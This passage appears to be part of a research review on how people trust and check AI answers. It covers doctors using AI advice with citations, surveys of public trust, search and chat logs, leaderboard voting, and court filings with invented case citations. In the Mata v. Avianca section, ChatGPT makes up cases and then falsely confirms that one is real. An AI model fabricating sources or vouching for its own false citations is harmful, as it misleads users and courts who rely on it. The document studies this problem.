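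Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they used the AI's answer depended strongly on whether they thought that a passage supported it:

| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
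| AI wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Following the citations was mostly sensible. On questions that three doctors had rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them saw a supporting passage and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But the citations misled doctors in the minority of cases where a passage seemed to support a wrong answer.

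Chanda and colleagues conclude that displaying citations made wrong answers look well founded. Their experiment can't establish this, because nobody saw the answers without citations. The doctors also knew the AI's answer when they judged the passages, so a doctor who was half persuaded may have read them too favourably. The bottom row of the table also covers only 48 decisions. The result differs from the effect of citations on lay readers, who rarely opened them in Ding and colleagues' study. These doctors had to read the passages, which Chanda and colleagues had stripped of source names so that a prestigious title couldn't sway anyone, and some were misled by what they read rather than by the mere presence of a reference.

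Whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often it is wrong when the doctor is right. Doctors accepted 64% of the AI's corrections and 35% of its errors. At those rates, the tool would lower accuracy only if cases in which the AI was wrong and the doctor right were more than about 1.8 times as common as the reverse. In this study they were less than a third as common (48 versus 171).

### Doctors who ignore right advice

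Doctors using AI sometimes follow wrong advice and sometimes fail to use correct advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through up to six cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors using the model therefore missed most of the benefit it could have provided, as did the members of the public in Bean and colleagues' experiment. Dermatology doctors likewise did not adopt about a third of the correct answers that would have fixed their mistakes.

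Results have improved since then. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors using AI still didn't clearly do better than the AI alone.

Expertise may reduce both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced doctors identify rare blood diseases but made no difference to specialists. Biased lists removed much of this benefit. Less experienced doctors therefore have the most to gain from such a tool but are also the least able to notice when it fails.

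All of these experiments used written cases or stored images, often with far more errors than a working product would make. There is less evidence from real clinics, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot called PreA assisted with consultations. A classifier trained to distinguish doctors' notes from consultations with and without PreA did little better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. A comparison of average notes could still miss a doctor who occasionally accepted a wrong suggestion, which is the error the laboratory experiments were designed to provoke.

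## Surveys of public trust in AI

Pollsters reach far more people than experimenters do and can ask about the tools those people actually use, but they collect opinions about AI rather than decisions about particular answers. In one large poll after another, many people say they use AI tools but far fewer say they trust AI. Some of the gap comes from how each questionnaire defines "use" and "trust".

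### Trust in AI as a whole

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these surveys, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, questioning 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They report that 66% regularly and intentionally used AI, but only 46% were willing to trust it.

"Regular" use here includes using AI once every few months. The trust question, "How willing are you to trust AI?", covered AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare and AI in human resources. Trusting meant being willing both to rely on a system's output and to share information with it. Of the respondents, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither willing nor unwilling. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* says that more than half of people are "unwilling to trust AI", which is true only if that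 19% are counted as unwilling.

People rated AI's competence higher than its safety. About 65% agreed that AI systems give accurate, reliable output and a helpful service, while 52% agreed that they are safe and ethically sound. In Finland, half thought AI systems helpful and only a third thought them safe. The share who believe AI works (65%) is almost the same as the share who use it (66%). Worries about privacy and social harm don't give people a reason to disbelieve an answer, so much of the apparent paradox disappears once those worries are set aside.

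*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026. In the survey, 49% of adults used chatbots, about a quarter used them daily, and 13% got news from them. Over the next 20 years, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 40% expected a negative one. Among adults under 30, 66% used chatbots and 48% expected AI to harm society, so at least 14% did both.

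A forecast about society is different from a judgement of whether a chatbot's answers are right. About three in ten adults, or roughly six in ten chatbot users, said chatbots helped keep them informed, and only 5% of adults said chatbots made them less informed.

*Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) puts chatbot use at 33% in 2024, which would make the rise to 49% very fast. But Pew changed its question in between, so some of the rise could come from the new wording. Pew used to ask only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one.

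### Trust in health information

Health polls are more relevant here because they measure whether people trust AI to give reliable information. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries, conducted between February and November 2023. One question was "How much do you trust an AI to provide reliable information about your health?" Of the 13,507 who answered it, 43.9% chose "much" or "very much", 38.1% chose "medium", and 18% chose "little" or "very little".

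"Less than half trust AI" is accurate but a little misleading, since outright distrust was uncommon. The respondents were patients who happened to pick up a form, about half of them in radiology departments, and 72% said they knew little or nothing about AI. When asked to imagine an AI as accurate as a doctor, 73% still wanted the two to make the diagnosis together with the doctor deciding, and 4% wanted the AI to do it alone.

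Two recent American polls seem to disagree sharply about how much people who use AI for health advice trust it. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. Of those who had used AI for advice on their physical health in the past year, 69% trusted AI tools "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of everyone else and about a third of all adults. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a West Health–Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults from late 2025. Among people who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 33% trusted it, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. 4% strongly trusted its accuracy.

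The answer options may explain most of the difference. Gallup let respondents say they neither trusted nor distrusted the information, whereas KFF counted "a fair amount" as trust. If the third of Gallup's respondents who chose neither had said "a fair amount" instead, Gallup's trust figure would have been 66%, close to KFF's 69%. Reports that one-third or two-thirds of users trust AI health advice could therefore reflect the same lukewarm opinion.

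### What people say about checking

About two in three employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The first figure is the share of employees who had skipped the evaluation, not how often they skipped it.

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people recruited from technology-oriented online communities, most of them students and daily users. Of these, 67% agreed with the statement "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". Both this and the previous result can be true, since someone who usually checks before acting can still accept some output unchecked. When asked what they always verify, 68% named factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas.

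Pyae also found no detectable link between checking and trust. The correlation was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). When Pyae dropped five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation was −0.12 (−0.28 to 0.04). The data are therefore also consistent with a modest tendency for more trusting users to check less.

In Gillespie and colleagues' analysis of employees, higher trust in AI at work did predict less critical engagement with it (a coefficient of −0.24). Their model also included AI literacy, which predicted more critical engagement (0.41). People with high AI literacy tend to both trust and scrutinise AI more, so the two effects could cancel out in a simple correlation like Pyae's.

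In a second poll, of 2,480 US adults in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 56% were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true from false in health information from chatbots. Among those who used AI for health at least monthly, the figure was 69%. In KFF's 2024 poll, 56% had not been confident. KFF suggests that this confidence may be why few people verify what they read, but its verification figures are for health information on social media, not from AI. The closest figure for AI is from the March poll, in which 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor, though some of them would have gone anyway.

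Percentages in small surveys can also mislead when they include people to whom the question barely applies. Blease, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, surveyed 115 patients and parents, most of them American and highly educated. They report that 78% had not discussed AI-generated information with a clinician. But 52 had never used the tools for this purpose and so had little to discuss. Among the 63 who had used them, the share who had not discussed the information with a clinician could be as low as 60%.

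The main results are easier to compare side by side. A dash means that the survey offers no comparable figure.

| Survey | People and dates | Use | Stated trust | Self-reported checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | 48,340 people, 47 countries, Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | 66% at least every few months | 46% willing to trust AI | Two in three employees had relied on unevaluated output |
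| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, Feb 2026 | 49% use chatbots | – | – |
| KFF, March poll | 1,343 US adults, Feb–Mar 2026 | 29% for physical health in past year | 69% of those users, 18% of others | 58% of those users later followed up with a doctor |
| KFF, June poll | 2,480 US adults, May 2026 | 29% for health at least monthly | 56% confident they can tell true from false | – |
| Raynes and Maese | Over 5,500 US adults, Oct–Dec 2025 | 25% for health | 33% of recent users | – |
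| Busch and colleagues | 13,806 hospital patients, 43 countries, 2023 | – | 43.9% | – |
| Pyae | 153 chatbot users, mostly students | 67% daily | 37% generally trust answers | 67% double-check before acting |

### Why people use tools they don't say they trust

In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 66% of respondents used AI but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% of respondents used it without being willing to trust it.

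Convenience is the best-supported reason. In KFF's March poll, 65% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was wanting quick or immediate advice. Only 18% said a major reason was believing the information was as reliable as a doctor's. About one in five cited the cost of seeing a provider, and a similar share cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. These people may have no other way to get an answer, so it can be reasonable for them to consult a source they only half trust.

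Some people also save AI for questions where a mistake would do little harm. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 11% of ChatGPT users described deliberately adjusting their trust to the situation, and one relied on it for purchases and everyday questions but never for important questions outside their own knowledge. This is weaker as a general explanation, because many people ask AI about serious matters too. Among people in Gallup's survey who had recently used AI for health questions, about as many asked about physical symptoms (58%) as about nutrition or exercise (59%), and 46% asked about the side effects of medicines. A woman in Texas, quoted in an Associated Press story that PBS (2026) carried, asks ChatGPT about symptoms from her weight-loss injections and uses it "for anything that I'm experiencing".

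In Gallup's survey, 14% of recent users said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese put this at 14 million adults, but recent users make up a quarter of the adult population, and 14% of that group is closer to nine million. With either figure, some people act on AI advice when the consequences could be serious, although few of Gallup's users expressed strong trust in it.

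Another possibility is that people distrust "AI" as an idea but trust the product on their phone. The higher ratings for AI's technical ability suggest this. But Gillespie and colleagues found that people were about as willing to trust generative AI (44%) as AI in general (45%), so mentioning the kind of AI people use most didn't raise trust. A proper test would ask the same people about AI and about the chatbot they use, by name.

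Finally, respondents may give answers they think sound sensible, such as that they are wary of AI or double-check its work. People rarely checked the citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment, so a 67% rate of double-checking looks high, though the people and tasks were different. But over half of the employees Gillespie and colleagues surveyed said they avoided revealing their use of AI and presented its work as their own, and almost half admitted using it in ways that broke company policy. Since people admit to this, a wish to look good is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

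### Trust and accuracy

These polls can't establish whether people trust AI too much or too little, because they don't measure how often the tool was right on the questions each person asked. Two people can both report "a fair amount" of trust when one uses a current model to explain a lab result and the other uses an old free model to check a drug interaction. One may trust the tool far too much and the other too little.

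KFF also didn't test whether the 69% of monthly users who felt able to tell true health information from false could actually do so. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read AI exam answers were only slightly better than chance at a similar task, which gives reason to doubt the users' confidence.

In the 17 countries that Gillespie's team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who saw them as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. AI models improved a great deal over those two years, but the results are hard to compare because the earlier survey took place just before ChatGPT came out, when people asked about "AI" would have thought of other systems. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people learned about the tools' limits by using them, in which case the fall could be a correction of earlier overtrust.

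### Who trusts AI more

Differences between countries are larger than almost any other in these surveys. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Differences in age and education didn't account for this gap. Country figures ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. But online panels can't reach people who are offline, who make up a larger share of the population in poorer countries, so the Nigerian figure may represent Nigerians with internet access better than the population as a whole.

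Within countries, younger people, university graduates, high earners and people with AI training reported more trust, but these patterns didn't hold for every question. In Pew's poll, adults under 30 used AI the most and were the most pessimistic about its effect on society. Among the hospital patients surveyed by Busch and colleagues, general views of AI in medicine were significantly associated with health but not with age or education. Half of the patients in very good health would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 26% of those in very poor health.

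Patients who said they knew more about AI also tended to have more confidence in it. Of the 211 who called themselves experts, 77% had much or very much confidence that AI could improve healthcare, compared with 36% of those who had never heard of AI. It is less clear whether knowledge makes people more careful. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to say they regularly engaged critically with AI (53% against 40%), but they were also more likely to report inappropriate or complacent use (63% against 46%), even after Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for how often employees used AI.

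Users trust AI more than non-users do (69% versus 18% in KFF's poll). Good experiences could explain the gap, and 92% of people who had asked AI about their physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the responses. But people who already trust AI are more likely to try it, and those it disappoints may stop using it and then be counted as non-users. A poll that questions people only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

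### Trust after errors

Encountering an error doesn't reliably lower trust. Ryser and colleagues asked 187 ChatGPT users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a model. About 68% had encountered one. When asked how hallucinations affected their trust, 49% said not at all, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. At least 17% of the users must therefore have encountered a hallucination and trusted the tool as much as before. Some of these users already had little trust in it, including one who had been "very skeptical from the beginning".

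People who became warier often did so about a particular kind of task. Pyae's respondents described doubts about particular failings, with mistakes in mathematics among the most common. Lee and See call this specificity, and it is sensible if a tool's errors cluster in the same way. Other reactions were broader. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it altogether after seeing an example of a hallucination in the questionnaire. Another said the example cast doubt on every answer AI had ever given them. Neither seems to have known about hallucinations before, whereas people who already knew tended to describe a gradual decline in trust. A first error may spread doubt more widely than later ones, but testing that would mean following the same users over time.

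## Records of how people use and check AI answers

Most of the chatbot users in Pyae's survey said they double-check information before acting on it. Browsing histories and chat logs show what people do with working products, without relying on self-reports. But these records rarely show what a person believed or whether the answer was right.

### Opening the sources

Since 2024 Google has placed AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on many of its search pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) describes what 900 US adults did after their searches in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked one of the summary's sources in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared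 with 16% for pages without one.

These figures are approximate. The researchers inferred a click when the next page a person visited matched a link, and they counted only the first three sources in each summary. They also reran the searches in April to find out which ones produced summaries. Google shows summaries more often for long searches and questions, which people might treat differently even without a summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusted the same data for such features and for each person's habits, and the difference in clicks on results remained.

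An experiment confirms that Google's AI summaries reduce clicks to outside websites. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, compared 396 Americans who used Google as usual with 374 whose summaries were hidden by a browser extension for two weeks. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no summary. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the summaries drew about 8% of all clicks.

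Many people therefore stop at Google's answer when they would otherwise have opened a website, though it's less clear that this is a mistake. Even with summaries hidden, 54% of these searches led to no outside click, and someone looking up a film's running time has little reason to open a second page. Participants found searching equally easy with and without summaries, but Agarwal and Sen didn't measure whether either group got correct information.

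Chatbot users may be just as reluctant to open sources, even when asked to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates put set questions to nine chatbots and evaluated the accuracy of the answers. ChatGPT had the highest rates of students hovering over references (about 22%) and clicking on them (about 12%). Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5 and stayed high even for chatbots with less accurate references.

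Ouyang and Narechania see a possible "trust gap" here, but 12 students are too few to establish one. They also don't specify in the main text whether the rates are shares of answers or of references. ChatGPT averaged 9.5 references per answer in a separate test, so clicking on 12% of them would mean about one click per answer, which is reasonable checking. Some answers were also easy to judge without a source, such as the one on why leaves change colour in autumn.

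### Questioning an answer in conversation

People can also check an answer by questioning the chatbot. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in two large collections of real conversations, most of them with ChatGPT or similar assistants. Of 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for support or confirmation ("checking") or disputed the answer ("challenging"). In the rest, the user carried on without visible doubt.

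Many of these answers invoked an authority without giving the reader a link to check. The chatbots invoked research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, but gave a web address in only 1.33%. The first figure may be closer to 21%, because a small audit confirmed only about two-thirds of the detected mentions. The second may be too low, because the published logs don't preserve every link that users saw.

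People checked and challenged answers more when the answers cited authorities, after adjustment for topic, model and answer length. The same was true when answers included web addresses. This is evidence against the idea that signs of authority simply make readers less critical. It doesn't show that these signs make readers more critical, since chatbots may cite authorities mostly on subjects that people already argue about.

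The features of an answer predicted whether the user would next accept, check or challenge it barely better than chance, with a discrimination score of 0.551. The topic, the purpose of the request and the stage of the conversation were slightly better predictors, at 0.592.

Much of the questioning came from a minority of conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, the tenth with the most questioning had a questioning rate above 70%. Conversations in this top tenth made up 14.0% of those about technical help but only 5.2% of those about writing. Feedback could explain the difference. People who run a chatbot's code soon find out if it fails, and in experiments by Jones and colleagues, a bad record made people warier only when they learned the right answers.

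The logs do not show checks made outside the conversation, so someone who looked up a claim elsewhere and found it correct would count as accepting it without a check. The analysis also excludes any answer the user did not reply to, which may be the one they acted on.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. In about 12% of them, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an app. The table shows how much more or less common certain behaviours were in those conversations than in the rest.

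| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

Users put more effort into directing work on artifacts but less into evaluating it. They also refined artifacts more often, and across the whole sample refinement was associated with much more questioning, so a lack of back-and-forth doesn't seem to explain why they evaluated artifacts less.

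Anthropic suggests that people may think work that looks finished needs no further questions. It also suggests that accuracy may matter less for some artifacts, such as the design of an interface, or that users may test a program or show a draft to a colleague outside the chat. The data fit all three explanations because the comparison is between different kinds of task.

### How paired votes work

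Some websites ask users directly which of two answers they prefer. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site's operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model a strength and assumes that:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* = strength of A − strength of B

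Two equally strong models each win half the time. A computer then finds the set of strengths that best fits all the votes.

To study style, researchers add a term for a feature of the two answers, such as their length:

*d* = strength of A − strength of B + *c* × (feature in A's answer − feature in B's answer)

They rescale the differences so that the coefficients (*c*) for different features are comparable. If *c* is zero, the feature has no association with votes. If *c* is 0.334 and the two models are equally strong, the answer with one more unit of the feature wins 58% of the time.

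### Citations in two sets of votes

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from the public on chatbots that search the web. For about 800 conversations, a language model read the cited pages and decided whether each one supported the claim attached to it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with answers to scientific questions, and collected 20,832 votes in a project that began with 102 researchers. The table shows the coefficients from both.

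| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | Counted with irrelevant ones |

In Search Arena, irrelevant citations helped an answer win votes almost as much as supporting ones did. Between equally strong models, one more unit of either type would give an answer about 57% of the votes. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the presence of citations alone may influence users. This fits Ding and colleagues' experiment, in which people rarely opened citations.

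The votes alone don't show whether citations caused the preference. Voters liked longer answers, which have room for more citations of both kinds. Citations may also be a sign of more thorough research. One search model, Sonar Pro, won 64% of its contests with a large amount of search material and 58% with a medium amount. Some of the "irrelevant" sources were loosely related to the claim, and others differed from it so subtly that a voter would have had to read the page closely to notice.

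SciArena's voters, by contrast, favoured answers whose citations supported the text over those whose citations didn't. Their expertise could well be the reason, since they were researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers, and a specialist may know what a cited paper found without opening it.

But the two projects also differed in other ways. SciArena's original voters had an hour of training. Both models in each contest received the same 30 passages from papers, so a longer list of citations didn't indicate a wider search. Zhao and colleagues removed headings, bullet points and other formatting, so voters may have had less to judge by besides content. Their negative coefficient combines irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, which Miroyan and colleagues kept separate. Neither project showed the same pairs of answers to both specialists and the public, which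 would have isolated the effect of expertise.

Specialists also respond to how an answer looks. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, in which PhD-level annotators judged answers to research questions. Some answers had mismatched references, such as a numbered citation with no entry in the reference list. A one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 percentage points.

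A reader can spot this kind of mismatch without opening a source, so it is a feature of surface quality. Penalising it may still be sensible, because a missing entry prevents the reader from checking the claim and may mean that the model invented the source. But the result doesn't show that the annotators checked whether the sources supported the claims.

Length had about twice as large an effect in these comparisons. An increase of one standard deviation in length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points. However, all 169 pairs came from the same two models. If one model usually wrote longer answers and was also better in other ways, the estimated effect of length would include some of the effect of those other differences.

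Hou and colleagues also reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, adjusting for how varied an answer's sources were and how much of its content the rival answer lacked, both of which voters liked. With these adjustments, each standard deviation increase in citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found a small positive association. Length no longer had a clear effect. Zhao and colleagues' positive coefficients may therefore reflect voters' interest in broader coverage rather than a liking for long answers full of references.

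### Leaderboards and corrections for style

Public leaderboards rank AI models by strengths estimated from such votes. A model can therefore rise by giving better answers or by presenting them in a way that voters like. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes a correction that Chatbot Arena's operators introduced in August 2024. The correction adds four features of each answer to the regression that estimates the models' strengths: its length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists.

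The correction divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. Length mattered much more than any of the formatting features.

The rankings changed noticeably. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two smaller models that had ranked high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a separate list for difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first. Style had therefore affected which model looked best, at least among closely ranked models.

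In 2025 Arena, as the site's operator is now called, extended the correction to emoji and tone. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Those users wanted that tone, so treating it as decoration would be a mistake.

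Length raises the same difficulty. Suppose a model wins 58% of its contests against a rival, its answers are always one unit longer, and the coefficient for length is 0.334. After correction, the two models have equal scores. This is fair if the extra words are padding, but it removes deserved credit if the model writes more because it works through each problem and so makes fewer mistakes. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose randomised trials to solve it. Designers of other leaderboards must also choose what to count as style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and even how long an answer takes to load.

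A leaderboard corrected for style still measures preference, not accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that annotators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Some annotators may have noticed the factual errors but cared less about them, and others may have missed them. Adjusting for length or formatting can't correct for errors that voters missed.

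## Court filings with fabricated citations

Someone who votes for a wrong answer on a leaderboard may never learn that it was wrong, but in court the other side has a strong reason to look for mistakes, and judges publish what they find. Since 2023, judges have found many citations to cases that don't exist, most of them apparently written by AI tools. Some of their decisions also record what the person who relied on the tool thought, or claimed to have thought.

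### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year deadline under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

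In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel used sworn statements, a hearing and the chat history to reconstruct what the lawyers did. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practised for about 30 years but only in state courts. His firm had no subscription to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the leading legal databases, and its Fastcase account gave limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and assumed was "like a super search engine".

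He first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy extends the deadline. The reply supported the argument but cited no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and "more cases", and ChatGPT gave him summaries and excerpts of cases but never a full judgment.

Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing on 1 March. LoDuca read none of the cases. He testified that he was "basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors, and that he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

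Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cases. Schwartz had looked for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it, though his testimony leaves it unclear whether he looked before or after the filing. He told the judge he had assumed the case was unpublished or hard to access: "I just never thought it could be made up." He had also found two of ChatGPT's other cases on Fastcase, which may have reassured him about the rest.

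In April, Castel ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions. They submitted excerpts that they said an "online database" had made available, and did not admit until late May that ChatGPT had generated them.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case was real and available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. His first affidavit implied that he had asked before relying on the case and that the answer had misled him. Twelve days later he swore that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected the case was fake, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith. Because the accounts conflict, we can't say that ChatGPT's answer led to the filing. The exchange does show that asking a model to confirm its own citation doesn't verify it, because the model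 can make up the answer just as it made up the citation.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for research, and wrote that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done in March or April. He faulted Schwartz for his conduct after the warnings, and LoDuca for, among other things, signing the original filing without reading any of the cases it cited.

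### Why a fabricated citation is convincing

The citation for *Varghese* was 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). It means that the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit decided the case in 2019, and that the decision starts on page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. Before chatbots, a lawyer normally got these details by finding the case, so a well-formed citation was good evidence that the case existed. A language model can produce a well-formed citation for a case that doesn't exist.

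*Varghese* had every part of a real decision, and the volume, the court and the three judges it named all exist. But the docket number belongs to another case, the page number leads to a decision from a different court, and one of the judges sits on the Fifth Circuit. Schwartz later said the cases had seemed genuine because of their captions, "the names of the judges from the correct locations", and facts and analysis that "sounded authentic". This is unusually direct testimony that surface quality influenced a professional, though he gave it while defending himself against sanctions.

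Someone reading only the filing would have had to look up the citations to discover the problem, but the excerpts contained visible errors. *Varghese* starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about being denied boarding. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented decision, *Petersen*, cites itself as a precedent and confuses the District of Columbia with Washington state. The excerpts looked right only at a glance, so the lawyers who vouched for them either had not read them carefully or did not know enough to see the faults.

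Looking up a citation is quick, and Schwartz knew of free websites for doing so, but a lookup shows only whether the case exists. Someone has to read the decision to catch a false quotation or a real case that decided something else. In *Mata*, nearly all of the genuine cases in the filing failed to support the points the lawyers cited them for.

### Counting the cases

The most widely used record is the AI Hallucination Cases database, which the French legal scholar Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. He leaves out accusations that no court took up, and doesn't try to track all fake citations.

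Charlotin's database listed 1,522 cases at the end of May 2026. People without lawyers were responsible for 30 of the 50 most recent. Forty-two of the 50 involved invented material, usually a nonexistent case, and more than two-thirds involved a false quotation or a misrepresented source. Only six of the entries name the AI tool, and 39 list it as "Implied".

AI probably explains most of these fabricated citations. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes a Nebraska appeal in which a lawyer admitted citing two cases that didn't exist, couldn't explain where they had come from, and denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court didn't decide whether AI was involved, but another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, still listed generative AI as the system involved.

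The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by that date. He credits most of the fall to better AI models and tools.

The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the recent figures are probably incomplete. The database grew by 812 cases between the end of May and 23 November. If a third of the second quarter's cases date from June, only about 640 cases in the quarterly figures date from that period. The other 170 or so would be older decisions that Charlotin found late. If another 86 cases from the third quarter were found late, its total would equal the first quarter's. Court decisions also come months after the filings, so a better model released in the autumn could hardly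 have affected the autumn's count.

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* uses the database to identify the American lawyers involved in 114 cases from June 2023 to early October 2025. They came from 129 firms or government offices, of which 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. Courts or opponents had identified the AI tool in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT.

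Pfefferkorn's typical offender is therefore a small practice using ChatGPT on behalf of a plaintiff. But small practices dominate the American legal profession, as she notes, and ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot. To tell whether small practices or ChatGPT are overrepresented, we would need to know how many firms of each size use AI in their filings, and which tools they use. Large firms may also have staff who check citations before filing, which would lower their number of cases even if their lawyers trusted AI just as much.

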